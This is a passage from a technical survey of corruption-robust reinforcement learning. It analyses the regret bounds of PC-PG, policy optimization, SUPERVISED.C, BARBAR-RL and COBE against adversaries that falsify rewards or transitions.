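*PC-PG* (Agarwal, Henaff and colleagues, 2020) uses a task called a combination lock to show how badly policy gradient can explore even when no adversary corrupts the rewards. The agent's first action selects one of two locks, each a chain of levels. At every level, one of ten actions leads onward with a small negative reward, and the other nine lead to a dead end with zero reward. The reward is 5 at the end of one lock and 2 at the end of the other. With ten levels, an agent that acts at random reaches the end about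 once in ten billion episodes. Until then, the dead ends give it more reward than moving onward, so policy gradient learns to enter them quickly.

### How PC-PG builds coverage

Policy Cover-Policy Gradient (PC-PG) replaces the reset distribution with a mixture of the agent's past policies, called the policy cover. The algorithm starts with a uniformly random policy and runs in N phases. Zhang and colleagues adapted it for corrupted data, and each phase of their version has four steps.

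1. The agent repeatedly picks a past policy at random and follows it from the ordinary start state. It stops with probability 1 − γ after each step and records the last state and action.
2. It averages φφᵀ over these samples, multiplies the result by the number of policies in the cover, and adds the identity matrix. The resulting matrix Σ shows how much the cover has visited each direction in feature space.
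3. It gives a bonus of 1/(1 − γ) to every state-action pair for which φᵀΣ⁻¹φ is at least a threshold β.
4. It makes T updates of natural policy gradient on the reward plus the bonus, starting its training episodes from pairs that the cover reaches. In states where some actions carry a bonus, the policy simply chooses among those actions at random. The new policy then joins the cover.

In a table with one entry per state-action pair, φᵀΣ⁻¹φ equals 1/(1 + v), where v is the pair's visit frequency summed over all past policies. With β = 0.1, a pair keeps its bonus until v exceeds 9. The bonus equals the largest return that ordinary rewards can give in a whole episode, so the agent has good reason to try pairs it has rarely visited.

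On the combination lock, the random policy covers the first levels, and the bonus rewards visits to deeper ones. The next policy goes further, and the following phase can start training episodes from the levels it reached. The agent extends its coverage gradually, without having to guess the whole combination at once.

Agarwal and colleagues tested a neural version that uses PPO for the updates. They compared it with plain PPO and with PPO plus random network distillation (RND), a popular bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. The table shows the share of 20 uncorrupted runs that found the better reward.

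| Levels in each lock | PPO | PPO with RND | PC-PG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| 5 | 0% | 40% | 100% |
| 10 | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| 15 | 0% | 55% | 100% |

RND usually led the agent to the end of one lock, but the policy then became nearly deterministic and stopped exploring the other. PC-PG avoids this because it keeps older policies in its policy cover.

### Two places where false data enter

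Corruption first affects the covariance estimate. Feature vectors have length at most 1, so if a fraction ε of the samples is corrupted, the average of φφᵀ is off by at most 2ε in any direction. But the agent multiplies that average by the number of policies in the cover, so the error grows by the same factor.

Suppose an adversary wants to keep the agent away from a pair the agent has never visited, so it falsely reports a visit there in 1% of the samples. With β = 0.1, these false visits add up to v = 9 once the cover holds 900 policies, and the bonus for the unvisited pair disappears.

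The proof requires the total error in Σ to stay below 1/2. This holds if the share of false covariance samples in a phase is at most 1/(8N) and the batch is large enough. Since the shares average at most ε, the adversary can spoil at most 8N²ε phases. With N = 900, a share of 0.014% is enough to spoil a phase.

This count assumes that the covariance samples contain no larger share of false episodes than the phase as a whole. But when the target accuracy is high, these samples are a small part of each phase, and an adversary could concentrate on them. The published proof overlooks this. A simple remedy is for the agent to collect as many covariance samples as regression samples. This at most doubles the number of episodes, and the adversary can then at most double the share of false episodes among the covariance samples.

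The second place is the regression that estimates Q. As before, false rewards between 0 and 1 add a term proportional to ε to the mean squared error e. On pairs without a bonus, the proof bounds the resulting error in the fitted values by

√(βNe + βW²).

The factor βN replaces the κ used for a given reset distribution. It applies to every pair that has no bonus, so the agent doesn't need to know in advance which states the best policy visits.

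### From ε/α⁶ to d²ε^(1/7)

The rate follows from the number of phases. Below, we omit constants, logarithms, W and the horizon, and α is again the target accuracy.

The term βW² in the error above has to be at most α², so β is about α². A policy can collect a bonus only by visiting a direction that the policies in the cover have rarely visited, and in a space with d dimensions this can happen only about d/β times. Over N phases, the fraction of the agent's visits that earn a bonus is therefore about d/(βN). For this fraction to be at most α, N has to be about d/(αβ), or d/α³.

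With these settings βN is about d/α, so the regression contributes √(dε/α). Each spoiled phase can add a constant loss, and there are up to about N²ε of them, which contributes d²ε/α⁶. The suboptimality is then at most of order

α + √(dε/α) + d²ε/α⁶.

Unlike with natural policy gradient, a smaller α increases the corruption term here, because greater accuracy requires more phases, and a longer sequence of phases is more vulnerable to corruption. Zhang and colleagues balance α against ε/α⁶, which gives α = ε^(1/7). The three terms are then ε^(1/7), √d·ε^(3/7) and d²ε^(1/7), so the guarantee is of order d²ε^(1/7).

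This choice requires knowing ε, or an upper bound on it, in advance, whereas natural policy gradient and FPG do not. Overestimating ε tenfold raises α by only 39% and reduces the third term, but underestimating it tenfold increases the third term about sevenfold.

The proof covers only false rewards between 0 and 1. The algorithm as written uses SEVER for its regression, but the proof uses the lemma for ordinary least squares. It can be inferred that unbounded false rewards would not change the exponent, because SEVER's squared error of order √ε would make the second term √d·ε^(5/28), which is still smaller than ε^(1/7) for small ε.

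### When the bound becomes empty

In a one-step problem, where the best possible value is 1, Zhang and colleagues' bound of d²ε^(1/7) reaches 1 at d = ε^(−1/14), or about 1.4 features at ε = 1%. They state that the bound becomes vacuous once d reaches the order of ε^(−2/3), or about 22 features, but this does not follow from the bound, which is already about 250 at that point. For ten features to give a bound below 1, ε would have to be below 10⁻¹⁴.

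Even with a single feature, the bound is too large to be useful once the constants are included. With ε = 1%, one-step episodes and W = 1, the settings require about 140 phases, and the last term exceeds 3,000. The theorem establishes that the loss goes to zero with ε for a fixed d, even without a reset distribution. It does not show how much corruption a real agent will withstand, and Zhang and colleagues did not test the algorithm.

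Much of the weakness comes from the analysis. It sets α without accounting for d, and including d in the balance gives (d²ε)^(1/7). The proof also counts the damage from each spoiled phase in full, but the agent outputs a uniform mixture over all N phases, so each phase's damage should be weighted by 1/N. With that correction, the last term becomes dε/α³, and the rate improves to (dε)^(1/4).

If the adversary corrupts only rewards, the covariance estimate stays accurate, because the visited features do not depend on the reported rewards. The last term then disappears, and balancing the other two gives (dε)^(1/3). The table compares these rates for d = 10. Only the first row is a published result for PC-PG, and the next three are inferred from its proof. The last row is natural policy gradient with a given reset distribution and κ = d.

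| Case | Rate | ε = 1% | ε = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC-PG as published | d²ε^(1/7) | 52 | 27 |
| α chosen with d included | (d²ε)^(1/7) | 1.0 | 0.52 |
| Damage averaged over phases | (dε)^(1/4) | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| Only rewards falsified | (dε)^(1/3) | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| Reset distribution given | √(dε) | 0.32 | 0.03 |

The number of episodes required is another obstacle. For uncorrupted data, Agarwal and colleagues give a total of order W⁸d³/(α¹¹(1 − γ)¹⁵). At γ = 0.9, the horizon factor 1/(1 − γ)¹⁵ alone is 10¹⁵, compared with 10⁸ for natural policy gradient.

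### Why exploration has a price

Zhang and colleagues leave open whether an algorithm that explores can have a guarantee that does not depend on d. A small example, not from their paper, indicates that none can in the worst case.

Suppose an agent chooses left or right ten times, reaching one of 1,024 leaves of a tree. One leaf gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0. An adversary that sees where the agent is reports 0 whenever the agent reaches the rewarding leaf, so the agent observes only zeros until the adversary's budget runs out. For any algorithm that observes only zeros, some leaf receives at most about 0.2% of expected visits and at most 0.2% of the final policy's choices. If that leaf holds the reward, the adversary exhausts a budget of ε = 1% with probability at most 20%. The agent therefore loses about 80% of the available reward on average, however long it trains.

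A reset distribution that matches the best policy would prevent this, because a large share of training episodes would start near the rewarding leaf and the adversary could not falsify them all. For smaller ε, the same attack works on a tree with about 10/ε leaves. The tree's depth grows only like log(1/ε), so the bound for natural policy gradient with κ = 1 still goes to zero as ε does, while an agent without the reset distribution keeps losing most of the reward.

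Exploration thus makes an agent more vulnerable to corruption, in addition to requiring more episodes. An agent that has to search many places visits each of them rarely, so an adversary with a small corruption budget can falsify everything it learns about one of them. This happens when d is of order 1/ε, which is also where the rates (dε)^(1/4) and (dε)^(1/3) stop being informative. Where a simulator or a set of known starting situations can provide coverage, using it is therefore convenient and also protects against corruption.

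### Later exploring methods

No later work appears to improve on d²ε^(1/7) for an exploring policy gradient method under the ε-contamination model. Later research has instead made progress against an adversary that moves first, sets new rewards in each episode and leaves the transitions unchanged. *Policy Optimization in Adversarial MDPs* (2021) also builds a policy cover, using an artificial reward for unfamiliar state-action pairs. Its method was the first with provably sublinear regret in linear MDPs with unknown transitions when the agent observes only the losses of the actions it takes. The regret grows as K^(14/15), which *Refined Regret for Adversarial MDPs with Linear Function Approximation* (2023) lowers to K^(8/9).

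*Towards Optimal Regret in Adversarial Linear MDPs with Bandit Feedback* (2023) explains that such methods do not need κ because the exploration bonus removes the dependence on the mismatch between the states the best policy visits and those the learner visits. *Rate-Optimal Policy Optimization for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2023) also contrasts methods that explore with analyses that assume coverage.

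These papers measure regret in the rewards that the adversary sets. As in bandits, converting to true rewards adds at most twice the total corruption. If the adversary falsifies rewards within the normal range in a share ε of episodes, each of at most H steps, the average suboptimality in true rewards is therefore at most Regret(K)/K + 2εH. This bound is linear in ε, and its corruption term does not depend on d. The tree attack fails against these methods for the same reason that the earlier attack on the disputed state needs an adversary that sees where the agent is.

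The remaining weakness is slow convergence. With regret of order K^(8/9), the first term shrinks as K^(−1/9), so reducing it tenfold takes a billion times as many episodes. In small MDPs, *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (2026) gives a much faster rate when the total corruption is limited and the best action in each state is better than the others by a clear margin.

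## Policy optimization with a limit on total corruption

In tabular problems, policy optimization methods learn faster than the linear methods above. Like the linear methods, they need no reset distribution, and their guarantees assume an adversary that moves before the learner and does not change the transitions.

The model comes from *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (2018), which studies such an adversary in bandit problems. In the MDP version, every episode has H steps and begins in the same state. The papers use losses between 0 and 1 instead of rewards, so a click is a loss of 0 and a missed click is a loss of 1. The adversary sets a loss for every state and action, and the agent observes only the losses for the states and actions it visits.

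### A bandit algorithm in every state

These methods run a separate bandit algorithm in each state and give it the Q function as its loss. An identity called the performance-difference lemma justifies this. The expected regret against any fixed policy π is

Σ_s q(s) · Σₖ Σ_a [πₖ(a given s) − π(a given s)] · Qₖ(s, a),

where q(s) is the probability that π visits state s in an episode, πₖ is the agent's policy in episode k, and Qₖ is that policy's Q function under the losses of that episode. If the bandit algorithm has low regret in every state, the whole policy does too.

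Dann, Wei and Zimmert (2023), in *Best of Both Worlds Policy Optimization*, use follow-the-regularized-leader (FTRL) as the bandit algorithm. In each state, the agent chooses the action probabilities p that minimise

Σ_a p(a) · Σ_{j<k} [Q̂ⱼ(s, a) − Bⱼ(s, a)] + ψ(p).

The first part is the estimated loss of past episodes minus an exploration bonus B. The regulariser ψ keeps the probabilities from concentrating on one action too soon. If ψ is the negative entropy divided by a fixed step size η, the result is the multiplicative update of natural policy gradient. An action whose total estimated loss is D higher than the best action's is then exp(−ηD) times as likely to be chosen as the best action.

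The main version instead uses the Tsallis entropy −(2/η) Σ_a √p(a) as its regulariser, which leaves such an action a probability of about 1/(1 + ηD)². At ηD = 20, that is 0.2%, compared with two in a billion under ordinary entropy. The agent therefore keeps trying an action that early false losses made look bad. Dann and colleagues prove similar bounds for ordinary entropy with a carefully adjusted step size, but they are worse by a factor of ln²K.

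If the agent visits s and takes a, the estimate Q̂(s, a) is the loss from that step to the end of the episode, divided by the probability of both visiting s and taking a. Otherwise, the estimate is zero. The bandit algorithms described earlier use the same weighting, but with only the probability of the action. For example, if the agent reaches a state in 10% of episodes and takes an action there 20% of the time, a loss of 5 gives an estimate of 5 / (0.1 × 0.2) = 250.

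The estimates are noisiest in states the agent rarely visits. Without a bonus, the regret bound would depend on coverage, as the bound for natural policy gradient does through κ. The bonus is therefore larger in states the agent is less likely to visit. B(s, a) adds up the bonuses expected over the rest of the episode, multiplying by 1 + 1/H at each step.

With this correction, the bound contains only the bonuses that the agent collects, and rare visits offset large bonuses. The extra factors multiply to less than 2.72 over H steps, so they change the bound only by a constant factor. Dann and colleagues take this construction from *Policy Optimization in Adversarial MDPs*.

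### One algorithm for honest and hostile losses

Regret must grow like √K in the worst case, but it can grow like ln K when the losses are uncorrupted and each state has a clear best action. A best-of-both-worlds algorithm achieves both rates without advance knowledge of which case applies. The proof uses one regret bound in two ways.

Let N be the expected number of times the agent takes an action other than the best one. In simplified form, the analysis bounds the regret R by √(cN), where c depends on the size of the problem and on ln K. Since N is at most HK, R is at most of order √K, up to logarithmic factors.

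If the losses are honest, each wrong action also costs at least some gap Δ, so R is at least ΔN. With corruption it is at least ΔN − C, because false losses can hide part of the cost. Hence N is at most (R + C)/Δ. Writing U for c/Δ and inserting this into the first bound gives R² ≤ U(R + C), and therefore

R ≤ U + √(UC).

The agent uses neither Δ nor C. In *A Blackbox Approach to Best of Both Worlds in Bandits and Beyond*, Dann, Wei and Zimmert (2023) state the argument in general form and show how to get similar results from algorithms built only for the worst case. Their procedure protects one candidate action at a time and replaces it when the agent has chosen one other action at least half the time over a sufficiently long period.

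### The bounds from 2023 to 2026

The gap Δ(s, a) is how much more loss the agent expects from taking action a in state s than from taking the best action there, if it acts optimally afterwards and the losses are honest. With known transitions, Dann and colleagues prove the bound above with

U = Σ_s Σ_a H² ln K/Δ(s, a),

where the inner sum runs over all actions except the best one. With unknown transitions, U depends only on Δ_min, the smallest gap between the best and second-best action in any state. The table omits constants, logarithms and the number of actions.

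| Work | Transitions | Worst-case regret | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dann and colleagues | known | √(H³SK) | H² · Σ 1/Δ(s, a) |
| Dann and colleagues | unknown | √(H⁴S²K) | H⁴S²/Δ_min |
| Li, Tsuchiya and Yamanishi (2026), in *Data- and Variance-dependent Regret Bounds for Online Tabular MDPs* | known | √(H³SK) | H² · Σ 1/Δ(s, a) |
| *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* | unknown | √(H⁴S²K) | H²S⁴/Δ_min |

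Suppose that every visit to the news site lasts ten pages. The best policy shows essays on the first nine pages and a quiz on the last, which yields 3.2 clicks per visit. For visitors who aren't bored, the gap between the two actions is 0.2 on the last page, 0.3 on the page before it and 2.7 on the first. Bored visitors click on nothing, so their gap is zero, which makes U infinite and leaves only the worst-case bound. The site can avoid this tie by showing bored visitors only one kind of page. The reciprocals of the remaining gaps add up to 14.4, so U is about 30,000 clicks for a billion visits, or 0.00003 per visit.

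At this scale, the terms the table omits matter more. With about 20 states, the leading worst-case term is 0.03 clicks per visit, but both of Dann and colleagues' bounds for known transitions also contain a term of order H⁵S|A|² ln K, which is 0.17 clicks per visit. The difference between √K and ln K starts to matter only after about 40 billion visits. With unknown transitions, the leading worst-case term alone is about 2 clicks per visit.

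Li and colleagues, who published the first of their two papers in February 2026, reduce the additional term to about 0.02 in this example. Their agent predicts the next losses from past ones and uses its estimates of Q only to correct the prediction errors. The worst-case bound therefore shrinks when losses change little between episodes, or when the best policy's total loss is small.

They also prove a bound that needs no gaps. Apart from constants and a lower-order term, it is

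√(H²S|A|(𝕍K + C)) · ln K,

where 𝕍 is the largest total variance of honest losses that any policy meets in an episode. This bound covers the recommender even with its tie. If honest losses have no noise, the leading term depends on corruption alone and grows like √C. The recommender gains little, because its clicks have a total variance of 2.14, close to the maximum of H/4 = 2.5.

The second paper, from June 2026, extends the data-dependent bounds to unknown transitions. Its U is S²/H² times that of Dann and colleagues (four times in the example), because the agent needs a larger bonus while it learns the transitions. Li and colleagues show that even when the losses never change, learning the transitions can still give any algorithm a regret of order √(H²S|A|K).

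*Improved Regret via Variance-Aware Policy Optimization in Adversarial MDPs* (Schlisselberg, Cohen and Mansour, 2026) lowers the worst-case regret bound for known transitions to √(H²S|A|K), about a third of the previous bound at H = 10. The bonus in each state equals the step size times the variance of the bonus-adjusted Q values across actions. This bonus cancels the part of the regret bound that depends on which states the comparison policy visits. The remaining variances, summed over an episode, are of order H² rather than H³.

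### From falsified losses to true losses

Like the bounds for linear MDPs above, these bounds are all stated in terms of the falsified losses. Converting them to true losses adds at most 2C.

Li and colleagues define C by taking the largest change to any loss at each step of each episode and adding these up. Because a policy visits one state and takes one action per step, false losses can change its expected loss in an episode by no more than that episode's share of C. Over the whole run, switching from falsified to true losses can therefore raise the agent's total by at most C and lower the comparison policy's total by at most C. This gives

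true regret ≤ regret on falsified losses + 2C.

Dann and colleagues instead define C as the amount by which the losses violate the gap condition. By the same reasoning, their C is at most twice Li and colleagues' C, so the form of the bound does not change.

If the adversary corrupts a share ε of the episodes, C is again at most εHK. Dividing by K gives

average suboptimality ≤ (regret on falsified losses)/K + 2εH.

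The first term vanishes as K grows, leaving a lasting loss of at most 2εH. With ε = 1% and ten pages per visit, this is at most 0.2 clicks out of 3.2. The worst-case √K bound is enough for this result, and best-of-both-worlds guarantees only make the first term shrink faster.

The term √(UC) also matters less when performance is measured by true losses. It is never more than (U + C)/2, so the converted bound is of order U + C. If the adversary corrupts 100,000 of a billion visits, so that C is a million, √(UC) is about 170,000 clicks, while 2C is two million.

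Some bandit papers, such as *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019), measure regret directly on true rewards. *Best-of-Three-Worlds Linear Bandit Algorithm with Variance-Adaptive Regret Bounds* (2023) points out that a √C bound on falsified losses implies the usual linear dependence on C for true losses, but not the reverse. Converting a bound of U + C on true losses to one on falsified losses would add another 2C, so the bound would remain linear in C rather than recover the √C dependence.

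No algorithm can reduce the lasting loss much below 2εH. Suppose the first action leads to one of two chains of pages. In each visit to the known chain, either every page gets a click or none does, each with probability 1/2. In the unknown chain, the probability that every page gets a click is (1 − ε)/2 in one world and (1 + ε)/2 in the other, and otherwise none does. The earlier coupling argument applies even if the adversary falsifies only the rewards and cannot see which chain the agent enters. Choosing the wrong chain loses about εH/2, a quarter of the upper bound.

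The papers also differ in when the adversary chooses the losses. The worst-case theorems of Dann and colleagues and of Schlisselberg, Cohen and Mansour assume that it fixes all losses before learning begins. Li and colleagues let it react to earlier episodes, so their worst-case bound also covers a click farm that responds to changes in the recommender.

### An adversary that sees the action

The bound of 2εH looks much better than natural policy gradient's √ε guarantee, which exceeds the maximum value at ε = 1% and γ = 0.9. But the √ε guarantee holds even if the adversary sees each action before falsifying the reward and can also alter the transitions.

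The conversion to true losses fails against such an adversary. If the adversary raises the reported loss every time the agent takes a certain action, the agent sees the same data as if that action's loss had been raised in every episode. The argument therefore holds only if C counts every episode, including the many in which the adversary did nothing.

*Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* states that if a bandit algorithm has regret R without an attack, an adversary that sees the action can make its regret grow in proportion to K with total corruption of order R. A bandit problem is an MDP with one state and one step, so this result also applies to the algorithms of Dann and colleagues and of Li and colleagues. The paper also notes that best-of-both-worlds algorithms do not work against this adversary.

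An adversary needs less corruption to attack a learner that explores less, as in the attackable environments described earlier. Suppose two articles have click rates of 50% and 40%, and the adversary deletes two fifths of the better article's clicks, so that its rate appears to be 30%. A learner with regret ln K/Δ chooses that article only about 2,000 times in a billion visits, ignoring constants, and the adversary falsifies about 400 visits. A learner with regret √K chooses it about 316,000 times, so the same attack requires about 150 times as much corruption. In both cases the learner loses 0.1 clicks on almost every visit.

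Natural policy gradient with a uniform reset distribution shows each article in half of its training visits, no matter how the policy changes. To make the better article look worse than the other, the adversary has to falsify at least 5% of all training visits. However, showing both articles equally often loses an average of 0.05 clicks per training visit compared with always showing the better one. The √ε guarantee excludes this loss because it covers only the policies that training produces.

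Some bandit algorithms keep regret low even when the adversary sees the action. The algorithm in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* tries all remaining actions equally often and eliminates one only when its average reward is below another's by more than noise and the whole corruption budget could account for. If the learner knows C, regret is of order √(|A|K) + |A|C. The lasting loss is therefore again linear in ε, but it is |A| times as large as against an adversary that moves first, and no algorithm can avoid this extra factor.

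If the learner doesn't know C, the paper's bound combines a √K term with a C² term. The paper proves that any bound that adds a power of C to √K must have an exponent of at least 2 on C. The C² term makes the bound uninformative when the adversary corrupts a constant share of episodes. *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (2024) finds a similar separation between weaker and stronger adversaries in linear bandits.

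These results suggest that the square root in √ε is not simply due to letting the adversary see the action. The limit proved earlier for bounded rewards is only of order ε, so a better analysis or algorithm may close the gap.

### Altered transitions

The performance-difference lemma weights the regret in each state by how often the comparison policy visits that state. With fixed transitions, these weights are the same in every episode, so low regret in each state gives low regret overall. If the adversary also changes the transitions, the weights change from episode to episode, and a state may count heavily in just the episodes where the agent did badly there. Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour (2026), in *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses*, identify this as the reason the usual analysis of policy optimization fails.

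If the adversary controls every transition, and the agent observes only its own path, the worst-case regret grows exponentially with H. Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour therefore study environments in which it controls the transitions only at Λ fixed steps of each episode, for example at one vulnerable router in a network. Their algorithm tracks how often the agent reaches each state given what happened at those steps, which stays the same across episodes. Its regret is about

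√(H²K S^(2Λ+1) |A|^(Λ+1)),

so each vulnerable step multiplies the bound by S√|A|, however extreme the changes are. This algorithm optimises visit frequencies for the whole episode rather than running a separate bandit algorithm in each state, and its regret counts losses in the altered environment.

The other approach is to limit the total change to the transitions. Wei and colleagues' bound of √K + C for small MDPs does this, but it uses value-based learning. The policy optimization bounds above require the transitions to stay fixed in every episode, so they do not extend to changing transitions.

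## Optimistic value-based learning with a limit on total corruption

Several value-based methods can cope with altered transitions as well as false rewards, as long as the total corruption C is limited. Most of them rely on optimism. For each action, the agent computes the highest value consistent with its data, then takes the action with the highest such value. A rarely tried action could still be very good, so the agent tries it. If the data are uncorrupted, it either earns a high reward or learns that its estimate was too high.

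### How false rewards defeat optimism

Lykouris and colleagues build on a standard optimistic algorithm called UCBVI (upper confidence bound value iteration). The agent records the average reward r̂ for each state and action, and how often each next state followed, p̂. Before every episode it works backwards from the last step and computes

Q̄(s, a) = r̂(s, a) + Σ p̂(s′ given s, a) · V̄(s′) + b(s, a), with b(s, a) ≈ H√(L/N(s, a)).

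V̄(s′) is the highest Q̄ in the next state, H is the number of steps, N(s, a) is the number of times the agent has tried action a in state s, and L is a logarithmic term. The bonus b covers the sampling error, so with uncorrupted data Q̄ is very unlikely to be below the true value.

The bonus does not account for false data. In the example of the two articles, the click rates are 50% and 40%, the learner makes one decision per visit for K = 1,000,000 visits, and the bonus is √(ln K/N). An adversary reports no click whenever the learner shows the better article. After 87 such reports, that article's average is 0 and its bonus is just under 0.4. The other article's highest plausible click rate stays above 0.4, so the learner never shows the better one again. The learner loses about 100,000 clicks because of these 87 false rewards, 60 of which occur within roughly the first 2,200 visits.

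An adversary that moves first can do this too. UCBVI chooses actions deterministically, so anyone who knows the algorithm and the history can calculate its next action.

If the agent knows C, it can offset the corruption with a wider bonus. Corruption that totals C can move an average of N rewards by at most C/N, so the agent adds C/N to the bonus. In the example, the adversary lowers the expected reward by 0.5 in each of 87 visits, so C is about 43.5. The extra bonus of 43.5/87 = 0.5 raises the better article's highest plausible rate back to 0.9. Over a whole run, the extra bonuses for one action total at most C(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K), or about C ln K. Wei and colleagues give the regret of such a variant as √(S|A|K) + S²|A| + S|A|C, apart from logarithms and powers of H.

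C is usually unknown, and setting it wrong hurts performance. If C is set to 10,000 and nobody attacks, the agent shows the worse article about 97,000 times in a million visits and loses nearly 10,000 clicks. If C is set far too low, the original attack succeeds.

### SUPERVISED.C

Lykouris and colleagues avoid guessing by running many learners, called layers, at once. Layer ℓ keeps its own data set, which receives each episode with probability at most about 2^(−ℓ). If the adversary corrupts 10,000 episodes, layer 14 receives fewer than one of them on average, because 2¹⁴ is 16,384. A small addition to its bonus then keeps its estimates valid. But it learns slowly, because it receives at most about 61 of every million episodes on average.

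The slow, robust layers restrict which actions the fast ones can choose. In every state, layer ℓ + 1 passes layer ℓ a list of permitted actions, which excludes any action whose highest plausible value is below the lowest plausible value of another action. Each layer then chooses optimistically from its list. If false rewards make a bad action look best in layer 3's estimates, layer 14 eventually rules that action out, and layer 3 must choose another. Until then, the agent may take the bad action about C times for each time that layer 14 observes it, which is roughly why C multiplies the regret.

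Elimination alone is not enough in a task of H steps. A bandit learner can pick at random among the actions it has not yet ruled out, but a learner that does this over H steps may almost never reach the states that matter. Lykouris and colleagues prove that its regret can be exponential in H, so they keep optimism inside each layer.

Different layers may also visit different states, and a robust layer cannot evaluate actions in states it never visits. The agent therefore changes layers during an episode. It starts in layer 1, and at each step it moves from layer ℓ to a more robust layer n with probability 2^(−(n−ℓ))/(2nH). The agent stores the data in the last layer it reaches.

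For a table of states and actions, the regret is at most of order

CH³√(HS|A|K) + H⁶|A|(S²C + SC²),

apart from logarithms. C counts corrupted episodes, and the adversary may alter rewards and transitions after seeing the agent's randomised policy for the episode. If the best actions are better than the others by clear margins, a term that grows only logarithmically with K replaces the first one, but C still multiplies it. For linear MDPs with d features, the bound contains C²√(dK). Regret here is defined in the corrupted environment, which Lykouris and colleagues bound by the regret on true rewards plus CH.

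The constants are too large for this bound to be useful in practice. For the recommender with two states, two actions and ten pages per visit, a single corrupted episode makes the second term 12 million clicks, while the best policy earns only about 3.2 million clicks in a million visits.

### Multiplied and added corruption

Even without those constants, a bound that multiplies C by √K is much weaker than one that adds the two. In the earlier comparison of regret bounds, with K = 1,000,000 and ε = 1%, C is 10,000 and C√K alone is 10 million. A learner that earned no reward would have a regret of at most a million, so the first bound guarantees nothing. The sum C + √K is only 11,000, or 0.011 per episode.

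More training widens the difference because the multiplied form, divided by K, is ε√K, which grows with K. At a million episodes, C√K is informative only if the adversary corrupts fewer than one episode in 1,000. At 100 million, the adversary must corrupt fewer than one in 10,000.

Several methods for linear problems have the intermediate form √(CK), which is nearly ten times as large as the added form at ε = 1%.

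### Policy elimination

Chen and colleagues were the first to obtain a regret bound in which corruption is only an added term when the transitions may be altered too. Their method, BARBAR-RL, treats each complete policy as one arm of a bandit and works in epochs of increasing length. At the end of each epoch, it estimates how far every policy falls short of the best one. In the next epoch, it runs a policy with an estimated shortfall of Δ̂ for about 1/Δ̂² episodes. A policy that looks bad gets few episodes but is never eliminated, so if early false rewards made the best policy look bad, later and longer epochs can correct the estimate.

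The adversary has to act before it knows which policy the agent has drawn, so it cannot target the few episodes that test a particular policy. Each policy's tests therefore contain only their proportionate share of the corruption.

Even the small recommender has about a million deterministic policies (two actions, two states and ten steps give 2²⁰), so the agent cannot test each one separately. Instead, a subroutine called EstAll reuses the same data to evaluate many policies. It stores every observed reward and next state under the state and action that produced it, then joins these samples into simulated episodes of the policy being evaluated. The agent runs that policy in the real environment only if the simulation runs out of samples too often. This is a form of reward-free exploration, in which the agent collects data good enough to evaluate any policy, whatever the rewards are. The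 number of real episodes grows with the logarithm of the number of policies, but the computing time grows with the number of policies.

If EstAll needs more episodes than it should, the adversary must have altered the transitions substantially, so the agent discards the data and restarts the epoch.

The guarantee separates changes to rewards, with total size Cʳ, from changes to transitions, with total size Cᵖ. Omitting logarithms, the regret on true rewards is at most of order

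S²|A|^(3/2)H² min(√H, √(S|A|)) · √K + S|A|Cʳ + S²|A|²H²Cᵖ + (Cᵖ)²/H + CᵖCʳ/H².

The last two terms come from a scenario in which the adversary corrupts one epoch without being detected, then repeatedly forces the agent to restart the next one, so the agent keeps relying on bad estimates that it cannot correct.

The squared corruption in the earlier comparison therefore comes from altered transitions. If the adversary falsifies only rewards, the corruption term is linear, S|A|Cʳ. At a constant share ε, this term allows a lasting loss of at most S|A|εH per episode. Since the loss can't exceed H anyway, this is informative only if ε is below 1/(S|A|), which is 25% for the recommender and 0.05% for a task with 1,000 states and two actions.

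Drawing policies at random offers no protection against an adversary that sees them. For such an adversary, Chen and colleagues propose a second algorithm, which does eliminate policies permanently, but only when their estimates differ by more than a corruption of about √(HK) could cause. Its regret is of order √K + (Cʳ)²/(S|A|H³) + S|A|H(Cᵖ)², with the same factors in front of √K. The bound now squares the reward corruption too, so it is uninformative when a constant share of episodes is corrupted.

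Both algorithms estimate the values of whole policies but never the Q function of the optimal policy, so neither is strictly value-based.

### Model selection over guesses of C

Wei and colleagues return to optimistic learners with a widened bonus and use the data to choose which value of the total corruption C to assume. Their procedure, COBE, starts several copies of one algorithm, with copy i assuming that C is at most 2ⁱ. In each episode, COBE draws one copy at random and follows it.

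The smallest guess, 2ᵏ, is about √K, because corruption below √K adds no more to the regret than ordinary learning does. COBE runs the copy with this guess in more than half of the episodes, and each higher copy i with probability 2^(k−i−1). If K = 1,000,000, the smallest guess is 2¹⁰ = 1,024, ignoring constants. If the true C is 10,000, the smallest guess that covers it is 2¹⁴ = 16,384, and COBE runs that copy in about one episode out of 32. That copy is exposed to about a thirty-second of the corruption, so its bonus needs to allow for about 512 instead of 16,384. It still learns from about 31,000 episodes, compared with 61 for the corresponding layer of SUPERVISED.C.

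COBE also checks the guesses against each other by comparing the copies' total rewards, after dividing each total by the probability of running that copy. If the adjusted total for a copy with a low guess falls below that of a copy with a higher guess by more than noise and the copies' regret bounds can explain, then C must exceed the smallest guess. COBE then drops the copy with the smallest guess and starts again from the next one. Otherwise, even a guess that is too low has done little harm, and COBE can keep it.

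This method turns any suitable algorithm that needs to know C into one that does not, with nearly the same bound. With a robust variant of UCBVI as the base, the regret is of order √(S|A|K) + S|A|C, ignoring lower-order terms and powers of H. Here C measures corruption in both rewards and transitions, and regret is computed from the true rewards. Wei and colleagues describe this as the first bound that is worst-case optimal in K and C when C is unknown. The corruption term still includes the factor S|A|, so the 0.011 per episode is a best case. If the transitions stay fixed, policy optimization avoids this factor in the lasting loss.

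The adversary may react to past episodes but must choose its corruption before COBE draws a copy. If it could see the draw, it could concentrate its whole budget on one copy, and the argument about the 1/32 share would fail.

An extended version, G-COBE, replaces √K with 1/Δ when 1/Δ is smaller, where Δ is the gap between the best and second-best policies. It first identifies a candidate for the best policy, then keeps comparing it with a learner restricted to all other policies. If two policies tie for best, Δ is zero and the √K term remains.

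COBE is a wrapper, so whether the resulting method is value-based depends on the algorithm it wraps. UCBVI and its counterpart for linear MDPs, LSVI-UCB, are both value-based.

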